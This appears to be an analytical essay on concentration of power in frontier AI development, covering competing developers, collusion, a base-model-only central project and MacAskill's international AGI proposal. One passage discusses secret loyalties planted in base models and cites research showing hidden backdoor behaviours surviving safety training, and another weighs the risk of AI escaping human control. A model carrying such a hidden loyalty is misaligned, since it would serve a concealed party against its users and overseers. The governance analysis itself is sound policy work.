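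A longer interruption would be harder to cover. Based on Epoch's revenue figures, OpenAI would have to grow to about 2.6 times its size to take over all of Anthropic's business. It couldn't do that quickly with its own chips, but Anthropic rents most of its machines, so their owners could lease them to OpenAI or run other models on them. Customers would probably face shortages and higher prices for some months, which is much better than having no frontier model.

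Having several developers also makes it harder for one group to gain control of AI by taking over a single company. A government, a foreign spy service or a faction of managers that took over Anthropic would still have OpenAI and Google as rivals. But having several developers also weakens a company that resists government pressure. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, the Defense Department could look for another supplier. The government would find it harder to get around a sole developer's refusal, but it would also have far more reason to take that company over.

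### Whether several developers really spread power

Power can remain concentrated even when three companies compete for customers. The three leading developers depend on the same chip factories in Taiwan, and all are American, so one government could give orders to all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also share an investor, Amazon, which sells both companies' models. An investor with stakes in two rivals gains little when one takes business from the other.

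In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction "in the hands of oligarchs". Having three companies instead of one would not give the public control. But nationalisation would give the technology to a government that already has an army and police. Nationalisation would spread power only if courts, the legislature and the public could restrain the government better than they can restrain companies.

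Companies might also collude. In the standard economic model, n equal firms share a monopoly profit until one of them undercuts the others. That firm takes the whole profit for one period, and then a price war leaves every firm with no profit. A firm keeps colluding only if a dollar of next period's profit is worth at least 1 − 1/n dollars to it today. That is 50 cents with two firms, 67 cents with three and 80 cents with five, so collusion is easier to sustain with fewer firms.

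Even five developers could collude if rivals could react to a price cut within weeks, because next period's profit would be worth nearly as much as today's. Falling prices suggest that they haven't colluded. The products change constantly, which makes it hard to agree on prices or detect cheating. A developer that hopes to pull far ahead of the others also has little reason to value a share of future profits from collusion.

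Collusion over rules is a more realistic concern than collusion over prices. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the private regulator that supervises American stockbrokers. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) reports that it should start work in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. Both have a stake in the outcome, since Meta is trying to catch up and Nvidia benefits from having many customers. The three companies planning the body also disagree on key questions, according to Inc. Russia, so they are not really acting as one company.

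Safety sometimes requires developers to cooperate, and the same cooperation makes collusion possible. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's proposed limits on how smart AI may become would depend on an agreement among developers. Companies that can negotiate and enforce that agreement could also work together against a new competitor or a law they oppose. Independent inspectors and published terms would make abuse easier to notice.

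Having several developers therefore gives the public real protection against the leaders of any one company, but much less against the US government, or against the industry when its members want the same thing.

### A project that only trains base models

Some proposals aim to stop the race between developers without giving one organisation control over how people use AI. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting a central project to pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The project couldn't sell services, so it couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or shape the products to suit its own interests. Only one organisation would be training larger models, so Western developers would no longer be racing each other.

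The sellers would depend on the project for their most important input. If it gave one of them a new model three months early, the others might lose their customers. A seller that discovered misconduct might keep quiet for fear of losing access. The law would have to guarantee every seller the same model on the same day and the same terms, and let them appeal to someone the project didn't control.

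The project would also still have the best AI for its own internal use. To test a model's ability to do AI research, it would have to turn the model into a research agent, and it could then use that agent to make a better one. A rule against selling services wouldn't prevent this. Inspectors would need to monitor how the project used its chips and compare its internal models with the ones it had handed over.

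Competition among sellers wouldn't protect the public against a secret loyalty in the base model, because all of the sellers would start from that model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that some hidden behaviours survive later safety training, so a seller's own fine-tuning might not remove the loyalty. Giving sellers the full weights would help a great deal, since several expert companies could then examine the model's internals, but it would also create more copies for spies to steal.

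This design could work as long as the central project was weaker than the institutions that supervised it. The project's sellers would have the knowledge and the motive to watch it closely, which is an improvement on an ordinary monopoly. But they could only report a breach. Some authority would still need the power to shut the project down, and nothing in the design ensures that one would have it.

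### MacAskill's international project

Altman's scenarios included a merger of the main developers into one international organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. William MacAskill's more detailed version, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is based on Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. He wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, while preventing any one country from controlling superintelligence.

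The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ calculations. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Countries that stayed out but respected the rules would receive part of the profits and could buy access to some models.

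The United States would have 52 percent of the shares and votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whose instructions it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree.

The second condition is essential, but the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent of shares set aside for later investors, but shares owned by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares out of the 77 percent that could vote. That would give it 67.5 percent of the votes, just enough to make every major decision alone. A final treaty could easily fix this, but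 the omission shows how much depends on the details of the voting rules.

Physical safeguards would support the legal ones. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders. One way is *secret sharing*, which splits a key into, for example, nine pieces, so that any six can restore it but any five reveal nothing about it.

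These measures are better than promises, but they have gaps. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that seized one might be able to copy them unless the chips prevented it. American police or soldiers could reach the American half of the machines and disconnect a foreign kill switch. MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse such switches. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

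The other founders' best leverage would be their place in the chip industry. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. The United States would struggle to expand its data centres if they stopped supplying it. But it could still use the chips it already had, so the threat would be powerful over years but weak over a few months of very rapid progress.

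The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members would have to replace within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, because the United States gave up its majority of the votes there in the 1970s. But the United States still needed other countries' telephone companies as partners and customers, while a country that controlled superintelligence might not need anyone else.

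*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises two similar problems with a global project. The project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and if it succeeded, it could become powerful compared with any single member. Giving the US a majority, as MacAskill proposes, might make the plan easier for the US government to accept, but it weakens the protection against one country's dominance.

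MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the most desirable feasible option, though he has become more hesitant since he wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will accelerate only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. If either is true, there is less need for a monopoly that can slow everyone down.

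### What would change the verdict against centralising

Hadshar and Davidson guess, with great uncertainty, that centralising Western AGI development would be bad on balance. Their main reason is the danger of concentrated power, since they know of no design for a centralised project with robust enough checks. They also doubt that the benefits would outweigh this danger, because they expect China to respond and think the US government could regulate and protect several companies well enough.

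They list several ways this guess could be wrong. It might be possible to secure one project against theft but not several. China might lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead and reduce racing. Someone might design a project that reliably sold its services and couldn't carry out a coup. Regulation might also fail to restrain competing companies. This looks more serious than it did when they wrote in December 2024, since two years later the United States had no comprehensive frontier AI law. But as they recognise, a government unable to regulate three companies might also run a single project badly, so this failure would count against both options.

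The case for several developers also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose that centralising development would cut this risk by a tenth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 10 percent would oppose centralising, because it would lower that risk by only 1 point while raising the risk of dictatorship by 3. Someone who puts it at 50 percent would support centralising, because the reduction would be 5 points.

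They are more confident that the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single accountable project would be better than several companies under rules that wasted their time without preventing disasters, and several well-regulated companies would be better than a monopoly run by a few people close to the president. They therefore favour work that would help whether there is one project or several, such as better protection against theft and reliable ways to rule out secret loyalties.
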